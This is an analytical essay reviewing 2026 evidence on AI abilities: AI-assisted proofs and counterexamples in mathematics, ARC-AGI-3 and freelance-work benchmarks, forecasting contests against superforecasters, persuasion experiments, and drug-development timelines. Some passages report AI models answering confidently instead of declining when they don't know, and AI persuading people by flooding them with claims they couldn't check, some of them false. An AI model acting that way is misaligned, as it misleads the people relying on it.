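In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks on the proof and found no errors. Five days after the release, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and it passed too. People still don't understand the proof well. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and rests on thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove outright.

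This is good evidence that a capable enough mind can find what generations of experts missed. It provides little evidence about bottlenecks, because a proof needs no laboratory, or about a ceiling near human ability, because people who believe in that ceiling usually exempt mathematics.

### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs. Larger grids with well-chosen spacing give more pairs per point, but the total still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

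An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The conjecture ruled out every positive δ, so even this tiny value disproves it.

We can treat the points of a grid as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these numbers with a sequence of ever larger number systems. Each contains many elements of size exactly 1, so two points that differ by one of them are one unit apart. Finally, the model mapped the points onto the plane. Much of the number theory was already in the literature, but the idea of letting the number systems grow without limit was new.

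The model reached the answer without human guidance, but people had chosen the problem and developed the mathematics it drew on, and they later improved the explanation. In the *Remarks*, nine mathematicians then confirmed and shortened the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a further check in 14,831 lines of Lean. This check assumes two earlier published results, which the researchers compared with their sources by hand.

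Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks people missed the construction because it was unlikely that a good mathematician would both know the relevant theory well and spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, persisting with other number systems. AI can keep working on such an approach and draw on the relevant theory.

Another of the nine, Timothy Gowers, was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, since a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. A hint of k bits saves the expert from trying up to 2^k possibilities, which is about a million for 20 bits. The hint "look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, though it would have surprised most experts in this case. Gowers guesses that the whole disproof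 needs fairly few hints. In the Riemann case, Alpöge supplied some of the hints, and nobody knows how far Claude would have got without them. But Gowers points out that proofs needing many hints are hard for people too, and bets that AI's progress in mathematics is not about to level off.

The disproof also weakens the argument that people must be near a limit if many have tried and failed to do better, because in this case most experts had agreed for decades and were wrong.

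In July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture says that if the Jacobian is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another map of the same kind can undo the first, so no two inputs can give the same output. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map that breaks this rule. It turns (x, y, z) into three numbers:

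- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere. Yet (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, xy is −3/2, so the first number is

(−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Anyone who knows the algebra can check the rest by hand, but finding the map is much harder. Tao calculates that 1,329 coefficients of the Jacobian have to cancel, while a typical polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so blind search would be very unlikely to succeed. Tao and other mathematicians have since explained why the example works. The conjecture remains open for maps with two variables.

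This result is evidence against the view that AI only repeats what people have written, because people had looked for such a map and had not found one.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test from Chollet's series of puzzles, tries to prevent an AI from preparing by reading about the problem. It puts the AI in a small interactive world without stating the rules or the goal. The AI has to explore, work out the goal and then achieve it. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how efficiently the AI uses its actions compared with people. If people typically finish a level in 50 moves, an AI that takes 500 gets less credit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the test's launch, lists exploration, planning, memory and choosing goals among the abilities it requires.

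People could solve every environment when the test came out in March 2026, and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November they had improved enormously:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
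| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 79% | Not tested |

The setup, or "harness", is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It also puts the cost of Astra's 62.7% run at $26,000. Constantin (2026) stresses in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the higher score came from OpenAI's own harness.

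The standard score is the fairer comparison between models, because a company could tailor its harness to the test. But a business that wants a job done can use whatever harness works best, so the adapted score is better evidence of what AI could achieve when engineers have tailored the harness to the job.

This ability is not limited to the largest companies. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that can run offline. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

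These results bear most directly on Chollet's claim that people learn with nearly the best possible efficiency. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's finding that Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels. This shows that it is possible to learn more efficiently than people do, but not how much more efficiently. A model could beat people by a single move on every level, and Chollet expects marginal gains of that kind.

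Some of the rise may also come from developers preparing for the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable once training data began to target them. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and thinks the key question is how robustly Astra can model new environments.

The test is also some of the best recent evidence about learning on the job. A new employee changes with practice, but developers normally fix a language model's internal settings before anyone uses it, so whatever it learns at work has to go into notes, files or the text it is currently reading. Astra's scores suggest that a model can learn a small world quickly this way, and that a lot depends on how well its harness handles what it has learned. They don't show whether a model would keep improving through six months in the same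 job, where it would have to decide which of thousands of details will matter later.

### Paid work and longer tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests work closer to ordinary employment. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, giving AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as video animation, architecture and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

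AI agents went from succeeding on one freelance project in 40 to two in five within about a year. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that general AI is impossible because gaining one skill means losing another. But the best agent still falls short on nearly six projects in ten. These failures come from the AI itself rather than from the bottlenecks some people emphasize, such as laboratories or regulators, since a freelancer with a computer can do the whole job.

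Longer projects also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each hour of work right and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish an eight-hour task only 43% of the time. At 99%, it will finish 92% of the time. Small gains in reliability can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimated the length of task that AI models would complete in half their attempts. For the best model at the time, this was about 50 minutes of human work, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would reach nearly seven hours by December 2026. That is roughly in line with what the strongest agents do now, or even too low, since they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person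 a day or more.

The figure describes how long a person would need for the task, not how long the AI works, and succeeding half the time is not good enough for many jobs. Teams of agents can take on far bigger projects. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that agents converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This supports the idea that AI can have large effects by being fast and easy to copy, even where it is no cleverer than a good engineer.

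### Guessing and judgement

AI models still often answer when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In late October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at its highest setting, but 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

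Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions out of 100. If one guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, about 28% of its answers will be wrong. If the other guesses wrongly on only 4% of the rest, fewer than 3% will be. An owner could safely let the second model make far more decisions unsupervised, though both answer the same number of questions correctly. Guessing rates vary widely between companies' models, which suggests that frequent guessing results from how developers train a model and is not unavoidable in language models.

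Models' poor judgment of which research is worth doing seems harder to fix. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

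With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%. The November scores are therefore weak evidence that newer models have got worse, but they do suggest that models have improved at mathematics without gaining good judgement about research. The labels record experts' opinions of the proposals, not which projects eventually succeeded, so some labels could also be wrong.

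If current AI systems remain poor at judging which experiments are worthwhile, that will support the view that intelligence is only one input among many. An AI that can carry out any experiment but can't make that judgment will waste scarce laboratory time.

### Does cheap checking explain the pattern?

A popular explanation is that AI excels where a machine can easily check answers. During training, developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward only the correct solutions. Checking also helps when people use the model. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts is right. A perfect checker would let you find it, but without one you might have to pick an attempt at random, and your chance would still be 1%.

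People with very different expectations accept this explanation. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that the proof relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over several years. Biology and business have nothing comparable, so he doubts the method will spread. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and fears that this includes making better AI.

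Much of the record fits the view that AI systems do best where results can be checked quickly. Software usually comes with tests, a game shows whether a player has finished the level, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof. There is no such test for choosing between research proposals, because finding out which was better could take years.

Other results fit less well with the idea that AI does best where answers are easy to check. The OpenAI model wrote its disproof of Erdős's conjecture in one attempt, and people checked it afterwards, so it didn't need a proof checker to sort through thousands of failures. It may still have learned to reason that way from problems with checkable answers. Freelance work is expensive to judge, yet AI's score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold. Factual errors are easy to check for, but many models still guess when they don't know the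 answer.

The way a model's answers are scored can explain why it guesses. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing is better only when the model is more than 50% sure. So a check that is easy to run helps only if it measures what people want.

Mathematics also has a large, precise literature and doesn't require waiting for slow experiments, such as those that involve growing cells. To separate these advantages from ease of checking, researchers could compare tasks within one field that differ mainly in how easy they are to check. For instance, they might ask the same models to choose between AI research proposals, then run all the proposed experiments. If training on the results quickly improved the models' choices, the earlier weakness probably came from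 a lack of feedback. If it didn't, good judgement may depend on something that today's methods don't teach.

### How far this is from superintelligence

AI systems have done several things that people claimed they couldn't. Landgrebe and Smith could explain the theorems AI has proved by noting that the rules of mathematics are already known. They couldn't say the same of success on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose players have to discover the rules themselves. But the game worlds are small and stable, so the benchmark can't replace a long test among people.

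The evidence also counts against Hoel's argument that improving at some tasks means getting worse at others. Claude Fable 5.2 improved on earlier models at both unfamiliar games and freelance work. A trade-off could still appear at some much higher level of capability, but today's systems evidently haven't reached it.

Confident predictions of when AI will solve hard problems also look less reliable. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of it.

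Smith writes on Noahpinion that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here", but accepts that AI's abilities are very uneven. The case for AGI is reasonable, since the standard is a typical person's performance on most cognitive tasks, and most people couldn't do professional animation or architecture either. Marcus replies that a true AGI would not have needed Alpöge to guide it to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That standard is too high, because a typical person couldn't have proved it with any amount of guidance.

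A system with the uneven abilities that Smith describes would not qualify as superintelligent, because a superintelligence would have to far exceed large groups of experts on virtually all cognitive tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures only whether an AI has matched one professional, and the best agent usually hasn't. The models also trail experts on research proposals. The Riemann proof is a superhuman result, but Claude produced it with an exceptional mathematician, so it doesn't show what Claude would have achieved alone.

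## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the human ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. By December 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as the best people, but nobody had shown that they were more accurate. AI had clearly beaten expert persuaders in written conversations, but no experiment had tested whether it could persuade people to act against their own interest.

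### From beginners to superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. They give events numerical probabilities, such as a 15% chance of a ceasefire, rather than just calling them unlikely, so a tournament can later score their forecasts against what happened.

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison between superforecasters and machines. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Epoch AI explains that there are two types of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from databases, such as whether a share price will rise. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on or forecast events such as elections.

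ForecastBench scores everyone on an index that runs from 0 to 100. It takes the average squared error, adjusts it for the difficulty of the questions, and converts it like this:

index = 100 × (1 − √error)

Someone who answers 50% to everything has an average squared error of 0.25 and scores 50. A perfect forecaster scores 100.

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that the best models did only about as well as members of the public with little or no forecasting experience, even when the models could look up the news. By July 2025 models had improved. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, Lu (2025) tested them on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that they appeared to beat the site's crowd but were still significantly worse than superforecasters. A few months later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described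 a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts a system from the company Cassi AI at the top, which breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers these the better test because they often call for judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of numbers.

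The Institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The result is therefore not good evidence of a difference, though it doesn't establish that the two are equally accurate. The Institute says that the margins of error overlap substantially and are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

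It also warns that its superforecaster predictions date from 2024, and that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare them with newer systems becomes less reliable every month. The pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters were scored on just 57 market questions, none of which the AI systems answered. ForecastBench makes the scores comparable by subtracting the market's own error on each question. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

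### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them, then compares the team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In the next table, a score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
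|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in more than nine seasons out of ten.

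The contest is too small to detect a modest lead. The p-value implies that the true gap could be about six points either way. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a narrower range for the previous season, from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The bots' gain between spring and summer could easily be luck too, but their improvement since 2025 is much too large to be luck.

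The best human forecasters still outperform the best individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team lowered its score. All 274 together scored −12.08, probably because most were much weaker than the top ten.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August, when the summer contest was still under way. A year earlier de Neufville, a forecaster who has since worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. Results depend heavily on the software around the model. Preseen came third in the spring Cup, while *AI Forecasting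 in 2026* reports that a bot Metaculus had built from a Claude model and a news search came 33rd.

### Copying the market price

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but some of its objections are good. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares constantly improving machines with a July 2024 snapshot of people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. This difference matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction because they were most confident about teams.

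The benchmark gives people some of the benefit of pooling forecasts, since it uses the median forecast of 39 superforecasters. Cassi's system also combines several models. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing a crowd's median with one model is unfair to the model, which was a reasonable complaint about earlier rounds but not about Cassi's system.

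Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price on each market question, and forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that repeats the price will appear about as skilled at forecasting as the people who set it.

Dominus calculated that in August 2026 a forecaster who submitted every market price exactly as shown would have scored about 70.9 on market questions.

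| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The ordinary models depended almost entirely on the market price. They did barely better without it than a forecaster who always answers 50%, and when they were given the price, they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged. About three quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no higher than a forecaster that simply copied the market price.

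Copying the price shown can't explain Cassi's score, though. The system might have looked up a more recent price, but even copying the price on the day forecasts were due would have earned only about 72.3. When each entry is tested separately, only Cassi and the superforecasters clearly beat that later price. Neither result is conclusive, because a couple of the 527 entries would probably seem to beat the market by luck. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

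Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of forecasts about decisions by America's central bank, the Federal Reserve. The AI system did no better than the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it a little over 90%, and the AI at one point put it below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but this is one event, and the difference in squared error between forecasts of 100% and 92% is only 0.0064.

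Elections are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 American races the day before the vote. The superforecasters' average squared error was 0.086, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, and they stayed ahead whichever way the one undecided race went. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, they had been more confident than the market in Democrats who went on to win. That could reflect skill in judging each race or a single correct guess about the national mood, in which case the 16 races would provide little more evidence than one.

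### A shared ceiling or a point on the way up

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform people at forecasting, so their prediction has held so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology* was too quick to treat it as falsified or about to be, but its comparison with chess is a good reason to think the prediction could still fail. Chess programs also matched the world's best players for a short time, then far surpassed them.

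According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI forecasting will level off at or slightly above the human level if people are already close to the limit of how predictable the world is. Otherwise, it will keep improving until it is far ahead. Parity with people is consistent with both outcomes, but other evidence suggests that it is possible to forecast at least somewhat better than people do.

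Some of that evidence comes from combining forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* reports that Bridgewater's system was less accurate than the market on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, but that an average of the two was more accurate than the market alone. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the market price implies 60%, and the AI forecasts 85%. The AI's error is larger than the market's, but their average, 72.5%, is closer to the truth than either. If the market had already been at the limit, adding another forecast could not have helped. The market price therefore contained avoidable error, although the result doesn't show how much.

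Another sign is that human and machine forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, according to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. One surprise proves little, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But if the errors came only from randomness in the events, forecasters should sometimes overestimate progress too. Some experts deny that there is a problem, and AI may be an unusual subject.

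The evidence for a low ceiling is stronger for predictions about individual lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 160 teams received thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American children, collected from birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best entries explained about 23% of the variation in material hardship, 19% in grades, and around 5% in each of the other four outcomes. They barely improved on a simple model that used four facts about each family.

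In 2024 Ian Lundberg, Matthew Salganik and colleagues published interviews with 40 of the families, conducted to learn why prediction had failed. They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with large datasets and complex algorithms. But a sample of 4,000 is small for learning rare patterns. Researchers in Denmark trained a model called life2vec on the detailed health and employment records of millions of people, and it predicted who would die early much better than previous methods did. This suggests that some of the error in studies like Fragile Families comes from having too little data, though it doesn't overturn that study's result, because death is probably easier to predict than grades.

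Current tests may also make both people and AI look better at forecasting than they are. By Dominus's count, half of ForecastBench's market questions already had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so forecasters had little to disagree about. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the questions resolved so far tend to be short-term and about topics with plenty of data. It quotes Warren Hatch, who thinks people will keep an advantage when data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines learn only from the past. People do too, so Hatch would need to show that they learn more than machines do from a few unusual cases.

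Conditional questions may better show what forecasting can achieve. A government choosing a policy wants to know what would happen if it adopted the policy, which is harder to predict than whether it will adopt it. Researchers told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at answering such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying conditional forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

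A new ForecastBench round might show AI ahead, but a small lead would be weak evidence about how close people are to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Measuring the Metaculus gap to within one point instead of six would take about 36 times as many questions. Hiding market prices and comparing forecasts question by question would be more informative. Nearly identical probabilities from very different systems would suggest a limit. If a newer system gave probabilities of 90% or 10% where the best people gave 60%, and the events happened at the rates it gave, then human forecasters would be well below the limit.

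### Machines against champion debaters

The results on persuasion are much less close. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

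To find skilled human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The best performers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
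|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best entrants in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but this helped them only slightly, if at all. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI.

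The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

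At the same speed and length, the AI was no better than a champion debater at choosing what to say. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that people are already close to the limit. But fifty words may be too few for a better argument to show, and the AI was slowed down for the comparison, which doesn't happen in ordinary use.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They first talked to an AI or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

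Most of these effects faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and by then neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. An AI that talked to someone every week might keep its influence, but nobody has tested that. It would also need to keep that person's attention, whereas these participants were paid to stay.

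The results also may not apply to every kind of persuader. Everyone communicated in writing with a stranger, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. A friend, a family doctor or a salesperson talking face to face might do better than a debater typing to a stranger.

### How much a larger model adds

An earlier experiment offers rough evidence that more capable models will not be much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 people about 707 political issues. Training a model with ten times as much computing added only about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. If that trend continued, adding ten points would take about two million times as much computing.

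Developers have cheaper ways than adding computing to make a model more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect because the company had trained them differently after the initial stage. That difference is larger than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with asking them to be persuasive. For a small open model, having another model pick the most promising of at least 12 replies raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as a much larger commercial model's.

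Information about the listener helped surprisingly little. Models that knew people's initial opinions, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, gained less than one point. This gives little support to the fear that a superintelligence could find the perfect argument for each person, although a model that had read someone's messages for years would have far more information to use.

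The 1.6 points measure the return to model size rather than to intelligence in general. Size is only one way to make a model more capable, and the largest models in the study date from early 2025. But the results fit a task in which each improvement is harder to get than the last. They also suggest that AI beat the experts mainly by producing a lot of relevant material quickly.

### Acting against one's own interest

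None of these experiments tests Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasion prediction. Changing your mind about a British policy isn't acting against your own interest, and neither is giving 21 pence to a children's charity. The donation result is closer to a test, but people often give willingly, and no one could lose more than £1. However, the looser claim that AI can't persuade much better than people is false, at least for written conversations between strangers.

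A proper test would give people a choice in which one option was clearly worse for them. Participants might choose between a certain £50 and a lottery ticket worth £20 on average, with a persuader earning a bonus whenever they took the ticket. Researchers could compare AI systems with experienced salespeople, and check afterwards whether participants regretted their choice. The losses would have to be small for ethical reasons, so even a clear result would not show whether an AI could persuade someone to give up their savings. But if AI persuaded far more participants than the salespeople did, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If it did no better, its advantage would probably depend on supplying reasons, which are harder to find for a bad choice.

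## Whether thinking can replace experiments and machines

An AI can forecast an election or argue about policy using only a computer, but testing a new medicine requires people to take it, and building cars requires moving heavy parts. Better reasoning might reduce the number of experiments a project needs, and robots might make each one quicker. By late 2026 AI had clearly made early laboratory work more productive, but trials on patients still took years.

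### Fifteen years for one pill

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval than any other drug described as AI-designed. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. The American company Nimbus had been working on a TYK2 drug for about a decade when it announced success in a mid-stage trial in late 2022, according to BioPharma Dive.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
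| About 2012 | Nimbus starts work on TYK2 |
| 2017 | The drug company Celgene gets an option to buy the programme for $400 million |
| 2020 | Nimbus identifies the compound |
| November 2022 | The drug succeeds in phase 2 |
| December 2022 | The Japanese company Takeda agrees to buy it for $4 billion |
| December 2025 | Takeda reports success in two phase 3 trials |
| September 2026 | America's drug regulator, the FDA, accepts Takeda's application |
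| March 2027 | The FDA's decision is due |

Nimbus's chief executive, Keiper (2023), describes the 2017 deal, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives the due date.

Finding zasocitinib took about eight years, and testing and review will have taken about seven. If an AI had found the molecule instantly in 2012 and everything afterwards had gone at the same pace, patients could have had the drug in 2019 instead of 2027. That would have been a great benefit, but the whole project would have been only about twice as fast.

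Nimbus used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its researchers also estimated how strongly a patient's dose of zasocitinib would block TYK2 over a day. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* gives the result as about 91%, compared with 24% for Sotyktu, an older pill with the same target. Zasocitinib also did better when Takeda compared the two drugs directly. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% of those on Sotyktu. But nobody could have worked out from the 91% figure that about two thirds of patients on zasocitinib would still have some psoriasis.

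Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus's research president would not call it the "first AI-approved drug", noting that the compound dates from 2020. Sotyktu reached patients first, so zasocitinib is better evidence that computers can improve a molecule than that they can discover what causes a disease.

### Where drugs fail

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Much of that money goes to drugs that fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's figures for each phase of human testing. To these figures, the table's last column adds what better reasoning might improve.

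| Phase | Typical length | Drugs that move on | What better reasoning might improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | Avoiding toxic molecules |
| 2: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | Choosing the right target and the right patients |
| 3: benefit and safety, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Finding drugs whose benefit is easier to detect |

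Multiplying the pass rates shows that about six of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Teslo's pass rate for phase 3, about 58%, is twice the FDA's and would raise the total to 13.

Suppose companies start 100 drugs in phase 1 every year, and each takes as long as zasocitinib. The next table compares instant discovery with better choices, using the FDA's pass rates.

| Change | Years from idea to approval | Drugs that succeed, per 100 tested |
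|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 |
| Discovery becomes instant | 7 | 6 |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises to 90% | 15 | 8 |
| Pass rates in phases 2 and 3 double | 15 | 25 |
| Instant discovery, and phases 2 and 3 double | 7 | 25 |

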